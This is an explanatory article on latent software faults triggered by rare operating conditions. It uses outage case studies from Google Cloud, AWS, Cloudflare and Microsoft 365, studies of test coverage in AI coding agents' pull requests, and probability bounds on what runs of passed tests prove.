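# Latent failures in AI-generated software under rare operating conditions

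## What is a latent failure, and what makes an operating condition rare?

A latent failure is one that a running program would produce under conditions it has not yet met. The defect is already in the code, but the tests pass and users notice nothing wrong until load, timing, data or problems in another system combine in a way that nobody tested before release. Reliability engineers have studied such failures for decades in telephone switches, spacecraft, mainframe software and other systems. The subject has become more pressing because AI systems now write a large share of new code, and often its tests too.

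A fault is a defect in the code, whether or not it has ever caused trouble. A trigger is the input or system state that makes a fault take effect. A failure is an observable departure from what the software should do. It requires both a fault and its trigger, and Hecht, Hecht and Wallace, in *Toward More Effective Testing for High Assurance Systems*, define a failure as the coincidence of the two. Besides wrong answers, Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, count late answers as failures if the requirements set a time limit for a stated load. A latent fault is a fault in running software whose trigger has not yet occurred, and a latent failure is the failure that fault would cause.

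### A small program that leaks

Opening a database connection takes time, so a web service might keep 50 of them open in a pool and borrow one for each request:

```python
def handle(request):
    conn = pool.get()            # waits until a connection is free
    try:
        result = conn.query(request.question)
    except QueryError:
        return error_page()      # the connection never goes back
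    pool.put(conn)
    return page(result)
```

The connection returns to the pool only if the query succeeds. If the query fails, the user gets an error page and the pool permanently loses one connection.

The usual tests pass. A test that deliberately makes the query fail also passes, because the function returns the correct error page and the test's oracle (whatever decides whether a result is right) checks only the page. The 49 remaining connections are enough for the rest of the test run. Together, these tests execute every line.

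Suppose one query a day fails in real use, and the team restarts the service every week to install a new version. The service never loses more than about seven connections, and each restart restores them. This can go on for years. Then a database problem makes one query in twenty fail for a minute. At 100 requests a second, the service loses five connections a second, and after ten seconds the pool is empty. From then on, every request waits at the first line, including requests the database could have answered, and they keep waiting even after the database has recovered.

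The fault is the missing release on the error path. The trigger is the fiftieth failed query since the last restart, and the failure is that the service hangs. A burst of errors can cause this, but so can one failed query a day if the team goes a little over seven weeks without installing a new version, which would restart the service.

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues place an error between a fault and a failure, and define it as a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure later. Each lost connection is an error. Errors can disappear before anyone notices them, as these do at every restart. This makes the fault hard to diagnose, because an engineer who restarts the hanging service then sees a healthy one. Avižienis and colleagues call most of the faults that remain in large, complex software "elusive", because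 they are triggered by intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests that occur rarely and are very difficult to reproduce.

The textbook repair is a clean-up block that runs on every path, success or error. In *Release It!*, Nygard (2018) describes investigating an outage at an airline whose system had such a block. According to O'Reilly's *Case Study*, an extract from the book, the outage began with a planned database failover, a switch from one machine to another. The switch broke the connections that were already open, and the outage stranded thousands of passengers. Educative's *The Smoking Gun*, a course version of the chapter, traces the outage to a single uncaught exception in the handling of those connections, in a method whose clean-up block looked well made and had appeared in some Java books. Every thread that did real work was stuck in the same flight-search call,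 but the monitoring system kept getting answers during the outage because a separate set of threads was nearly idle.

### How often the trigger comes up

Software usually has too many possible inputs to test them all. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and Musa and Ackerman point out that an input that works may differ by a single bit from one that doesn't. The useful quantity is therefore the probability of encountering an input that causes a failure, which depends on how people use the software.

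Call one complete request or input put to the software a demand. The operational profile lists the things the software has to do and the conditions it meets, each with its probability in real use (engineers estimate these from talks with customers and studies of existing systems). The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a demand drawn from this profile ends in failure. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, which carries the older vocabulary of software reliability over to AI services, gives it as a sum for the simple case of a program that always responds to a given demand in the same way:

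probability of failure on demand = Σ p(x) · fail(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of demand x in use, and fail(x) is 1 if the software fails on x and 0 otherwise. The sum is the total probability of the demands on which the software fails.

Nobody can list every x, so it helps to group demands by operating regime, a range of conditions such as normal load, overload, failover or recovery. The sum then runs over regimes: the share of use that falls in each one, times the chance of failure within it. With invented numbers for a service like the one above:

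| Operating regime | Share of demands | Chance that a demand fails | Share × chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal load | 98.9% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Overload | 1.0% | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |
| Database failover | 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.0003 |
| All use | 100% | | about 0.00031 |

Failover accounts for one demand in a thousand but about 96% of the failures. A team that tested only under normal load, however thoroughly, would estimate the probability of failure at 0.00001, which is too low by a factor of about 30. A condition is rare when its share in the profile is small, so rarity depends on how the program is used, not on its code. If another customer runs the same program on a less reliable database and spends 1% of its demands in failover, its probability of failure rises almost tenfold. Zhao makes the same point more generally, noting that one user may often send the inputs that trigger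 a fault while another hardly ever does.

The formula treats each demand as if the system started fresh. The leaking service breaks that assumption, because whether a request succeeds depends on how many queries have failed before it. Including the state of the pool in the condition fixes this, but makes the list of conditions much longer. The number also doesn't show how failures are spread over time, which would matter a lot to most operators. At a steady flow of requests, 0.0003 could mean one failed request in every 3,300, scattered through the year, or a single total outage of about two and a half hours.

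Counting faults does not measure how often they cause failures. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. The 5,000-year faults still matter when software runs in many places at once. Across 5,000 installations, one such fault causes a failure somewhere about once a year.

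### Kinds of rare condition

Rare conditions fall roughly into six kinds.

- High load: a shop takes 200 orders a minute without trouble and loses some at 2,000, because a queue of fixed length drops the overflow.
- Large or odd inputs: a report loads a customer's whole history into memory and crashes for the one customer with eleven million rows.
- Unusual timing between concurrent tasks: two people book the last seat within the same few milliseconds, both checks find it free, and both people get it.
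- Failure of a dependency, meaning another system that the software relies on: a payment provider stops answering, and each request waits for it with no time limit.
- Long running time: a 32-bit counter of milliseconds goes back to zero after 49.7 days.
- Combinations: a server restarts at the busiest hour with an empty cache, and the database gets all the traffic that the cache normally absorbs.

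Different kinds of rare operating conditions can overlap. Avižienis and colleagues note that load above a certain level can disturb timing and synchronization, so a team that sees a failure under overload may be dealing with a timing fault.

Several of these kinds of rare condition send the program into code that seldom runs. Hecht and colleagues cite a French telephone switch in which the code for handling exceptions was 20% smaller than the code for switching calls, yet contributed about 2.5 times more to the failures that brought the system down. In failure reports for the Space Shuttle's avionics software, they found that rare events were the only identifiable cause in the safety-critical category. Reports that listed any rare events had 1.95 of them on average, so the typical serious failure needed two things to go wrong together. Some of this is a selection effect, because the shuttle's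 testers had already removed the faults that appear under ordinary conditions and left mostly those that need unusual ones, but the same is true of any well-tested program.

An experiment that Hecht and colleagues reanalysed shows the effect of combinations more directly. Teams at four universities wrote 20 versions of a program that computes acceleration from six sensors. The specification required the program to keep working after up to three sensors failed. Outside testers took over once each team was satisfied with its version. With one failed sensor, the programs passed slightly over 99% of the tests. With two, the failure rate was more than ten times higher, and with three, the programs failed most of the tests.

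Combinations of rare conditions are hard to test because there are so many of them. Just 20 conditions make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Rare conditions are often not independent, so two one-in-a-thousand conditions can coincide far more often than once in a million. For example, an overloaded database responds slowly and returns errors at the same time, and users who get an error page press reload, which adds load.

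### Who writes the code and the tests

Early AI programming tools completed the line or block that a developer was typing. A coding agent takes on a whole task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, with little human help. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model in a loop, where the model chooses an action, such as running the build or the tests, gets the outcome, and repeats this until it considers the task complete. The result usually goes to the project as a pull request, a proposed change that developers review before merging it.

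This has become an ordinary way to write software. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports GitHub figures showing that 17% of pull requests began with an agent's draft in March 2026 and more than 40% did in September. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) draws on a survey in which over 15,000 professional developers estimated how they had produced their code for work in the previous month. On average, they estimated that about 47% was written entirely by agents and about 27% with no AI help. These estimates are self-reported in broad bands, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

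Agents also write tests, and did so increasingly during 2025, according to *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026). But in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents and found no test changes in half of those that altered the program itself. People are not obviously better. Milanese and colleagues compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects and found that about 60% changed test code, whether or not an agent had taken part. Within the same project, and for changes of the same size, the odds of a test change were 1.65 times higher with an agent. In the 95 projects they could build, they detected no difference in how much of the changed code the tests executed.

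For latent faults, it matters more which lines the tests reach. Dipongkor and colleagues found that error handling had the weakest coverage. Tests never executed 81% of the Python lines and 86% of the Java lines that agents had added inside try and catch blocks, where the leak above occurs. These figures come from 1,356 lines of Python but only 43 of Java. The study doesn't compare agents' code with human-written code, and the French telephone switch suggests that neglected error paths are a much older problem than AI.

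This is to be expected from any author who writes code and tests together, because both are based on the same list, perhaps never written down, of things that can happen. If "the query fails and the connection stays out" is not on the list, the code doesn't handle it and the tests don't check for it, so passing tests are evidence only about the conditions the author thought of. For an agent, the loop may make this worse, since a passing test gives it no reason to look further. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and others in which three agents could repair failing tests, but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the program's updated behaviour.

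None of this settles whether AI-written code contains more latent faults than human code. That comparison should count failures in use, which depend on how often the triggers occur, rather than the number of bugs. A separate question is how to find such faults before users do, whoever wrote them. This would matter even if agents were exactly as careful as people, because agents are producing so much more code.

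## What do incident records show about rare conditions?

Companies that run large online services often publish accounts of their worst outages, and researchers have also studied large numbers of failure reports. Both sources describe real faults and what triggered them. The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 is a useful first case because the fault had been in production worldwide for months and none of the conditions that triggered it was extreme.

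### Microsoft 365, November 2026

On 12 November 2026, many customers of Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft 365, lost access to their mailboxes for almost a day. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the outage reached 74 countries and also disrupted Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive and the Copilot assistant. In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) attributed the outage to a latent Windows defect on its network gateway servers, which connect users to Exchange Online. The defect was present only in a configuration that Exchange Online used, not in the standard version of Windows.

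The fault dated from July, when Microsoft updated the gateway servers to fix an earlier problem. According to Microsoft's preliminary report of 15 November, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the company released the update in stages over several weeks and saw no issues. The new code then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

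The fault caused lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use shared data, and contention occurs when many tasks need the same lock at once and have to queue for it. A short queue goes unnoticed, but when the queue is long, waiting tasks pile up faster than the server can clear them. On the gateways, this backlog used up processor time and memory until the server stopped responding.

Three conditions coincided on 12 November. Planned maintenance had taken some gateway servers out of service, nearly 14% of capacity according to the preliminary report. Teams, which can use either of two separate gateway systems, had switched about 15 hours earlier to the one that also carries Exchange Online. Isolated servers in some regions began to fail during this period. Then North American traffic reached its daily peak. Microsoft wrote in the final report that this combination was within normal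 operating limits and would not have caused any disruption without the defect.

A safety mechanism turned some failing servers into a global outage. When a server stopped responding, the system automatically sent its traffic to the remaining servers. This is normally the right response, but the remaining servers had the same fault, and the extra load made them more likely to hit it. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding. If total traffic stays the same, losing 80% of the servers leaves each remaining server with five times its usual load. Microsoft had divided the infrastructure into separate units in different regions, but a further problem let the failure spread between them.

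The servers also looked overloaded, so Microsoft took about three hours from the first alert to establish that the load came from missing servers and not from extra traffic. Restarted servers failed again as soon as they received the waiting traffic, a self-sustaining pattern that engineers call a metastable failure. Constantin quotes a Microsoft executive as saying that the usual ways of undoing a change could not fix the problem quickly because the change was several months old. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the final report, gives the period of impact as 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC the next day, or 23 hours and 50 minutes. Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on 14 November.

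An outage this long is itself a rare operating condition for any software that depends on the service. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) quotes two examples from a news summary of the final report. Some delayed emails to consumer mailboxes inactive for over 30 days expired and went back to their senders as undeliverable. When Microsoft's security filter couldn't finish checking a link, some people who clicked it were offered a "Skip verification" button.

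### Why months of testing and use missed it

Microsoft had run load tests on the July update, and the update passed. According to the preliminary report, the tests concentrated on older, weaker machines with fewer processor cores. Such machines are a stricter test for many faults but an easier one for lock contention, because machines with more cores run more tasks at once, so more tasks try to acquire the same lock.

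The update also ran through three months of real use, a much larger test, without this failure. That period included more than 60 working days, each with a North American peak, so peak traffic alone was not enough to trigger the failure. The other two conditions were not extreme either. Removing 14% of the servers raises the load on each remaining one by about 16%, an increase that a busy service might also see from ordinary growth. The gateways had quite possibly been running fairly close to failure for weeks. Nobody could have learned this from the absence of failures, but measuring how long tasks waited for the lock might have revealed it.

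Hecht and colleagues describe a similar gap in the testing of industrial plant control software. They measured how many of the program's branches, the alternative paths it can take at each decision, were reached by different kinds of test. Tests on a plant simulator levelled off at about 65% of the branches. The simulator imitated plant malfunctions well but could not imitate a failure of the computer or of a data link, so the code for those cases never ran. Running the simulator for longer would not have helped, just as more hours of load on machines with few cores would probably not have helped Microsoft. Acceptance tests, which check the software against its requirements, stayed near 75% until about the 200th test cycle and then rose quickly above 95%. Hecht and colleagues think the testers had only then turned to rare conditions. Randomly chosen inputs reached 95% after about 50 cycles.

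### Code that seldom runs

The gateway fault was in code that was constantly in use, but many latent faults are in code that rarely runs. Hecht and colleagues report a case from the Deep Space Network, the system of antennas NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft. Project staff chose five frequently executed segments of the software and five rarely executed ones, which handled errors, backup equipment, start-up and calibration.

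During testing, the rarely executed segments showed fewer faults for their size than the frequently executed ones. In operation they showed more, even though the frequently executed segments ran for far more time. Failures in the frequently executed code came early in the first year. The rarely executed code took much longer to debug, and Hecht and colleagues thought it probably still held many faults at the end of that year.

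A low fault count in testing can mean that the code is good or that the tests exercised very little of it. A manager who used the Deep Space Network's test results to decide where to look for faults next would have moved effort away from the worse code. Ten segments from one project are weak evidence for any general rate, but the mechanism is simple enough that it should be common.

In the Space Shuttle failure reports that Hecht and colleagues reviewed, rare events played a larger role in severe failures than in minor ones. NASA rated severity from 1, for a danger to safety, to 5. Of the safety-critical and mission-critical failures that involved rare events, the great majority involved more than one. Rare events mattered much less in category 3 and were not the main cause in categories 4 and 5. Much of this difference may arise because, as Hecht and colleagues suggest, testers spend less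 effort on code that cannot cause a serious failure, so that code reaches final testing with its ordinary faults still in it. The pattern therefore may not mean that rare conditions are especially likely to cause disasters.

The experiment with 20 versions of a sensor program doesn't have this problem, because the experimenters decided how many sensors would fail. Its programs also failed far more often with each extra failed sensor. A poor specification is not an obvious explanation, since the organisers prepared it very carefully and had it validated independently. Hecht and colleagues concluded from this that test cases combining rare conditions are much more likely to find latent faults, including faults that don't need the combination.

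### Mishandled errors in distributed systems

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* by Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) is probably the largest study of this kind of code. It examined a random sample of 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that each affected all or most users of the installation.

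In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the program detected an error it should have survived but handled it incorrectly. The original problem was minor, such as a briefly unavailable disk or a late message, but the faulty error handling brought the system down. The leaking connection pool follows the same pattern.

Many of the mistakes were simple. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error-handling code was empty or only wrote to a log, shut down the whole system in response to a very broad class of errors, or contained a programmer's note to finish it later. Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. They also built Aspirator, a tool that searches source code for the crudest of these patterns without running it. In nine systems, it found 143 bugs and bad practices that the developers confirmed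 or fixed.

The findings on combinations of events are fairly encouraging for testers. Of all 198 failures, 77% needed more than one event, such as a machine restarting while a user wrote data, but 90% needed no more than three. Almost all could occur on three machines or fewer, so reproducing them doesn't take a large cluster. Order mattered in 88% of the failures that needed several events, so there is more to test. Twenty conditions can form 1,140 combinations of three, or 6,840 if order counts. Writing that many tests by hand would be impractical, but a computer could run them overnight if each took a few seconds.

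A study like this can only include failures that somebody managed to explain. Engineers can work out a failure with two steps more easily than one with seven, so long chains are probably under-represented. The Microsoft outage would also be hard to include in a count of events, because peak traffic and reduced capacity are levels rather than events, and the failure depended on how high the load per server went.

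### Three outages in 2025

Three large operators described the causes of their 2025 outages in unusual detail. All three outages began with a fault that had caused no visible trouble until something triggered it.

According to Google Cloud's incident report, its outage of 12 June began in Service Control, the system that checks permissions and quotas for each request to Google's services. On 29 May Google had added code for a new kind of quota check. It released the code region by region, but the new part ran only if a matching policy existed, and none did during the release, so the new check was never tested. Two weeks later a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. The new code tried to use a missing value, and Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had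 switched off the faulty code about 40 minutes after the outage began. In Google's largest regions, however, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on, and full recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 19 and 20 October resulted from the timing of automated updates. Many AWS services rely on DynamoDB, a database service, and programs find it by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. According to AWS's summary of the event, automated processes keep this entry up to date. One process writes plans, each a list of current addresses, and three independent copies of another process apply them. One of these copies became unusually slow. It checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but before it applied the plan, another copy applied a much newer one.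 The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with the old one. The fast copy deleted old plans as part of its routine clean-up, including the one now in use.

This left the DynamoDB entry for the Northern Virginia region with no addresses, and the automation could not repair it. Each process had done what its programmers intended, but the gap between checking and acting caused the fault, as with the double-booked last seat. Engineers restored the entry after just over two and a half hours. New virtual machines did not start normally until about 14 hours after the outage began, because the system that manages the physical servers had fallen too far behind to catch up without help.

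Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November that it traced to a module that scores how likely each visitor is to be a bot. The module loads a file listing the features that a machine-learning model uses, and Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes. The module had room for 200 features, and the file normally listed about 60. That morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that builds the file began to return duplicate rows. The list grew past 200 features, and the module crashed instead of rejecting the file. For a while the outage came and went, because only part of the database had the new permissions and good files alternated with bad ones. The engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

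The Cloudflare incident involved two faults. The query did not specify which database to use, and the permissions change triggered that fault. The query's wrong output then triggered the fault in the module. Either fault might have stayed latent for years without the other.

For each outage, including Microsoft's, it's possible to write down a test that would have brought fault and trigger together:

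| Outage | Fault | Trigger | Test that joins them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | New code cannot handle a missing value | A quota policy with blank fields | Give the new code a policy with each field blank in turn |
| AWS, October 2025 | A process acts on a check that may be out of date | One copy runs late while another applies a newer plan and cleans up | Pause one copy between its check and its write, and let the other finish |
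| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Module crashes if the list exceeds 200 features | Duplicate rows after a change of permissions | Load a list of 201 features |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Lock contention under load | More load per server, on machines with many cores | Load-test production hardware with a seventh of the servers removed and the Teams traffic added |

The tests for Google and Cloudflare would need only a few lines of code and would run in a moment. The AWS test requires a way to stop a process at an exact point, and the Microsoft test requires a lot of expensive hardware. So two of these four conditions were rare in use but would have been easy to create in a test.

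This failure looks easier to prevent in hindsight than it was. Before November 2025, the limit of 200 features was one of a great many limits in Cloudflare's software, and with only 60 features in use it must have looked like one of the safer ones. Somebody would also have had to decide what the software should do when a list exceeded the limit. Continuing with the previous list seems best, but a test that only loaded 201 features and expected an error message could have passed even if that error took websites down.

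Staged release, the standard protection against bad updates, failed to catch the faults at Google and Microsoft because it tests new code only under the conditions that occur during the release. Google's fault was triggered later by data that spread everywhere at once, and Microsoft's appeared only when load got high enough, which took months. Google concluded that it should have used a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn a feature on for a few users first, and that this would have caught the problem before it reached customers.

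### What incident records leave out

Operators write detailed public reports about large outages, but rarely about one customer in 10,000 getting a wrong invoice. Incident reports therefore over-represent faults in shared components, where one failure can spread to everything else, and under-represent faults that cause scattered or silent errors. A researcher who used only published outages to decide what to test would learn a lot about overload but almost nothing about plausible wrong results. Yuan and colleagues avoided part of this bias by sampling from ordinary bug reports, but a user still had to notice each failure and report it.

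It's also hard to get from incident reports to a probability, because they don't count the times when a rare event did no harm. Suppose a company has had ten outages, and a database failover played a part in nine of them. Failover looks very dangerous. If there were 100 failovers in that period, 9% of them ended in an outage. If there were 10,000, only 0.09% did. The relation is

P(failure | rare event) = P(rare event | failure) × P(failure) / P(rare event)

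Incident reports help estimate the first term on the right, but a tester wants the left-hand side. To calculate it, an operator would have to log every failover, overload and maintenance window, including the uneventful ones. For Microsoft, this would mean counting how often since July reduced gateway capacity, shifted Teams traffic and peak load had occurred together without a failure. The testers in the sensor experiment could calculate real failure rates because they knew how many tests they had run at each level.

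The number of causes in a report partly depends on where its writer chose to stop. Microsoft listed three operating conditions. Adding the problem that let the failure cross between regions and the automatic redistribution of traffic would make five. The average of 1.95 rare events per shuttle report presumably depends on similar choices, so the average is better evidence that combinations matter than that two is the usual number of events.

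Accounts also change as engineers learn more. An early Microsoft statement, reproduced in Tsai's *Microsoft Outage* (2026), linked the incident to an earlier network capacity upgrade. The preliminary report attributed the incident to the July fix, and the missing 14% of capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before. The final report attributes the reduced capacity to planned maintenance. A database of incidents built from first reports would get this case wrong, because it would record that something else had failed before the latent fault took effect, when the servers were actually out of service for routine work.

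Incident records can also be hard to access. Microsoft published the preliminary report in an administration tool that only customers' account administrators can open, and Tsai noted at the time that the full details were not on the public web. Hecht and colleagues faced a similar problem decades ago. They argued that serious failures are too infrequent in any one project to support firm conclusions, and described a plan by the US standards agency NIST to collect failure data from many companies and remove the names. They thought the main risk was that few companies would contribute, because of worries about privacy and trade secrets.

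The most serious gap in the records for comparing AI-written and human-written code is the lack of information about who wrote it. Google, AWS and Cloudflare did not state in their 2025 reports whether a person or an AI system had written the faulty code. Microsoft said that its outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", but this does not establish whether the engineers who prepared the July update had used an AI assistant. People can write these faults without AI assistance, since the failures in Hecht's and Yuan's older studies all predate such assistants.

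Naming the code's author in every incident report would not be enough to count latent faults, because they take time to surface. The fault at Google caused an outage two weeks after release, and the one at Microsoft after more than three months. The IBM data that Adams collected include faults that would take thousands of years of running to cause one failure. Much of the code that agents wrote in the autumn of 2026 has been in use for only a few weeks. Few of its latent faults can have been triggered yet, so a low number of outages traced to it would be weak evidence of how many it contains.

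## How much does a run of passed tests prove?

A few weeks without an outage and a night of passed tests are the same kind of evidence. Both are unbroken runs of successes, and simple probability limits how much such a run can prove.

Let p be a program's probability of failure on demand. It passes one test drawn from the operational profile with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, testers rule out every p that would have given the program less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

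p < 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a program passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure probability is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. So 300 passes put the probability below 1%, and 3,000 put it below 0.1%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. To show at 95% confidence that a service fails less than once a day on average, a team needs about three days' worth of demands without a failure.

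The 95% confidence level describes the method, not the chance that this particular program's failure rate is below the bound. If a team tests 100 programs whose failure rates are all slightly above the bound, nearly five will pass on average.

### Failure rates in AI-written programs

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write versions of a small missile-defence program, kept the 48 that passed 200 random tests, and ran each on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven versions never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. The summary statistics imply that most of the others failed on 419 inputs each.

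| Failures per million inputs | Chance of passing 200 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 99.9% | about 1,000,000 |
| 419 | 92% | about 7,150 |
| 10,469 | 12% | about 285 |

After 200 passes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1.49%, or 14,900 failures per million. All 48 programs had failure rates below this, so the bound was correct, but it could not distinguish the worst program from the 27 that never failed. After a million passes, the bound for those 27 was about 3 failures per million.

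Running more tests would take little time now. Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) describes a rerun of the experiment in which a million inputs for each of 56 programs took about 8.5 hours. At that speed, 7,150 tests of one program take about four seconds. The limit of 200 came from a 1986 experiment, when computing was much more expensive. When the million-input run was repeated with five other random seeds, two programs that had originally failed 421 times failed between 372 and 452 times. This is roughly the variation expected by chance, so a program's failure rate is fairly stable as long as the inputs come from the same source.

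### What the bound assumes

The bound assumes that testers draw the tests from real use, that the tests are independent, that the oracle is perfect and that nobody changes the code. The first assumption probably fails most often.

Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) tests that assumption on the same AI-written programs. The original inputs were points spread evenly over a square. When the points clustered towards the centre, three of the programs failed up to 3.9 times as often, while a fourth, in Python, failed less often. Passing 3,000 tests on evenly spread points gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. If the points in real use cluster and the program resembles those three, the correct bound could be nearly 0.4%. To correct the bound, a tester would need to know how the fault responds to the change in inputs, and a tester who knew that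 would repair the fault instead.

It's worse if the tests never produce some condition at all. Suppose a share w of real demands arrives under conditions missing from the tests. The tests say nothing about these demands, which might all fail, so the bound on the whole becomes roughly

p < 3/n + w

If database failover accounts for 0.1% of demands, tests under normal load can't bring the upper bound on the failure rate below 0.1%, however many are run, so a million such tests are hardly better than 10,000.

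Tests that repeat each other are not independent. Running the same 200 tests every night for a year produces 73,000 passes, but if the program always treats an input the same way, those passes provide no more evidence than the first 200. Chen, Lyu and Wong (2001), in *Effect of Code Coverage on Software Reliability Measurement*, found that standard models for predicting reliability from test results tend to be too optimistic for this reason. They reduced the weight of any test that neither failed nor reached new code. On a program for configuring antennas, one model had overestimated reliability by 3.1% to 12.4%, and the correction reduced this to at most 2.1%. The correction helped much less on an autopilot program, where the worst overestimate fell from 100% to 84%.

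The bound rises in inverse proportion to the share of failures the oracle detects, so an oracle that detects only half of them doubles the bound to 6/n. A worse case is an oracle that misses every failure of one type, which an average detection rate would not show. A test that checks the error page but not the lost database connection could pass a billion times without providing any evidence about the leak.

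A change to the code can undo the evidence from earlier tests, as an example in Driscoll's *Murphy Was an Optimist* shows. Engineers had tested two Fortran routines, A and C, with every possible combination of input and internal state. After a trivial change to A, a third routine, B, began to misbehave because of a bug in C, which had not changed. C's programmer numbered the bits in a word from 0, but the compiler numbered them from 1, so an attempt to set bit 0 altered memory 4,095 words away. In earlier builds, that location was in an unused part of B. The change to A shifted B slightly, and C then overwrote one of B's instructions. The exhaustive tests had covered C in only one arrangement of memory.

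### Why the remaining faults are rare ones

A program usually reaches release after several rounds of testing and repair, which remove the faults that cause frequent failures. Adams (1984), in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, measured the faults that remained in IBM's products. According to Shape of Code, Adams sorted them into eight classes by failure rate. Faults in the most frequent class caused a failure about once in 20 months of use, while those in the rarest class, a third of the total, caused one about once in 50,000 months, a 2,500-fold difference.

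Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repairs came from fixing a small number of frequent faults, which users encountered early. Each repair could also introduce a new fault. Once a product had been used for a total of some hundreds of months, a typical customer was better off waiting for a failure than installing every available fix.

Other programs show a similar spread in failure rates. Wagner and Fischer (2006), in *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates*, report that when faults in several Siemens telecommunications projects were ranked from most to least frequent, each fault's failure rate was roughly a constant fraction of the one before. In an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.11, 0.0026, 0.0021, 0.0012 and 0.0008 as they removed bugs. A line fitted to these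 figures falls by a factor of about four per bug, so each bug takes roughly four times as long to find as the one before.

If faults are spread out like this and every failure leads to a repair, the failure probability after T tests is about 0.7/T. Testing has probably removed the faults that cause failures much more often than once in T tests, and the much rarer ones add little to the risk. Most of the remaining risk comes from faults that cause a failure about once in T tests, whatever T is. Doubling the number of tests halves the failure probability, but no amount of testing removes every fault.

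### Very high reliability

For aircraft controls and similar systems, the required failure rates are too low to demonstrate by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure would have to be about ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

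They then consider two ways around this. One is to extrapolate from the rate at which repairs improve the program. Using the fitted line for Nagel and Skrivan's program, and assuming ten inputs a second, they calculate that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of these would take 340,000 years on average. Across all six programs in that experiment, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

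Another approach is to run three separately written versions and use the majority output. If each version runs once a second and fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, the system's failure probability is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. To rule out joint failures, a tester would have to measure their rate directly, which takes as much testing as the original problem.

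Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that make decisions infrequently in use but that testers can run quickly. If software makes one decision a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough by the same calculation. They doubt that this would help much with real-time systems. It could help with something like a monthly payroll run, if testers could check millions of payslips.

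Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They ask what a person should believe after a run of successes. Suppose that before testing, every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. By Bayes' rule, after n passes the chance that the next m tests also pass is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

A system that has run for 10,000 hours without failure has slightly better than even odds of surviving another 10,000, but nobody should be confident that it will survive a billion. Researchers have also considered other evidence, such as records of similar products and the quality of the development process, and found none strong enough to support such claims. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that can be claimed with scientific justification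 "relatively modest".

Most business software needs only modest reliability. Showing that the probability of failure is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests without a failure, which for many programs can be run overnight.

### What other evidence can add

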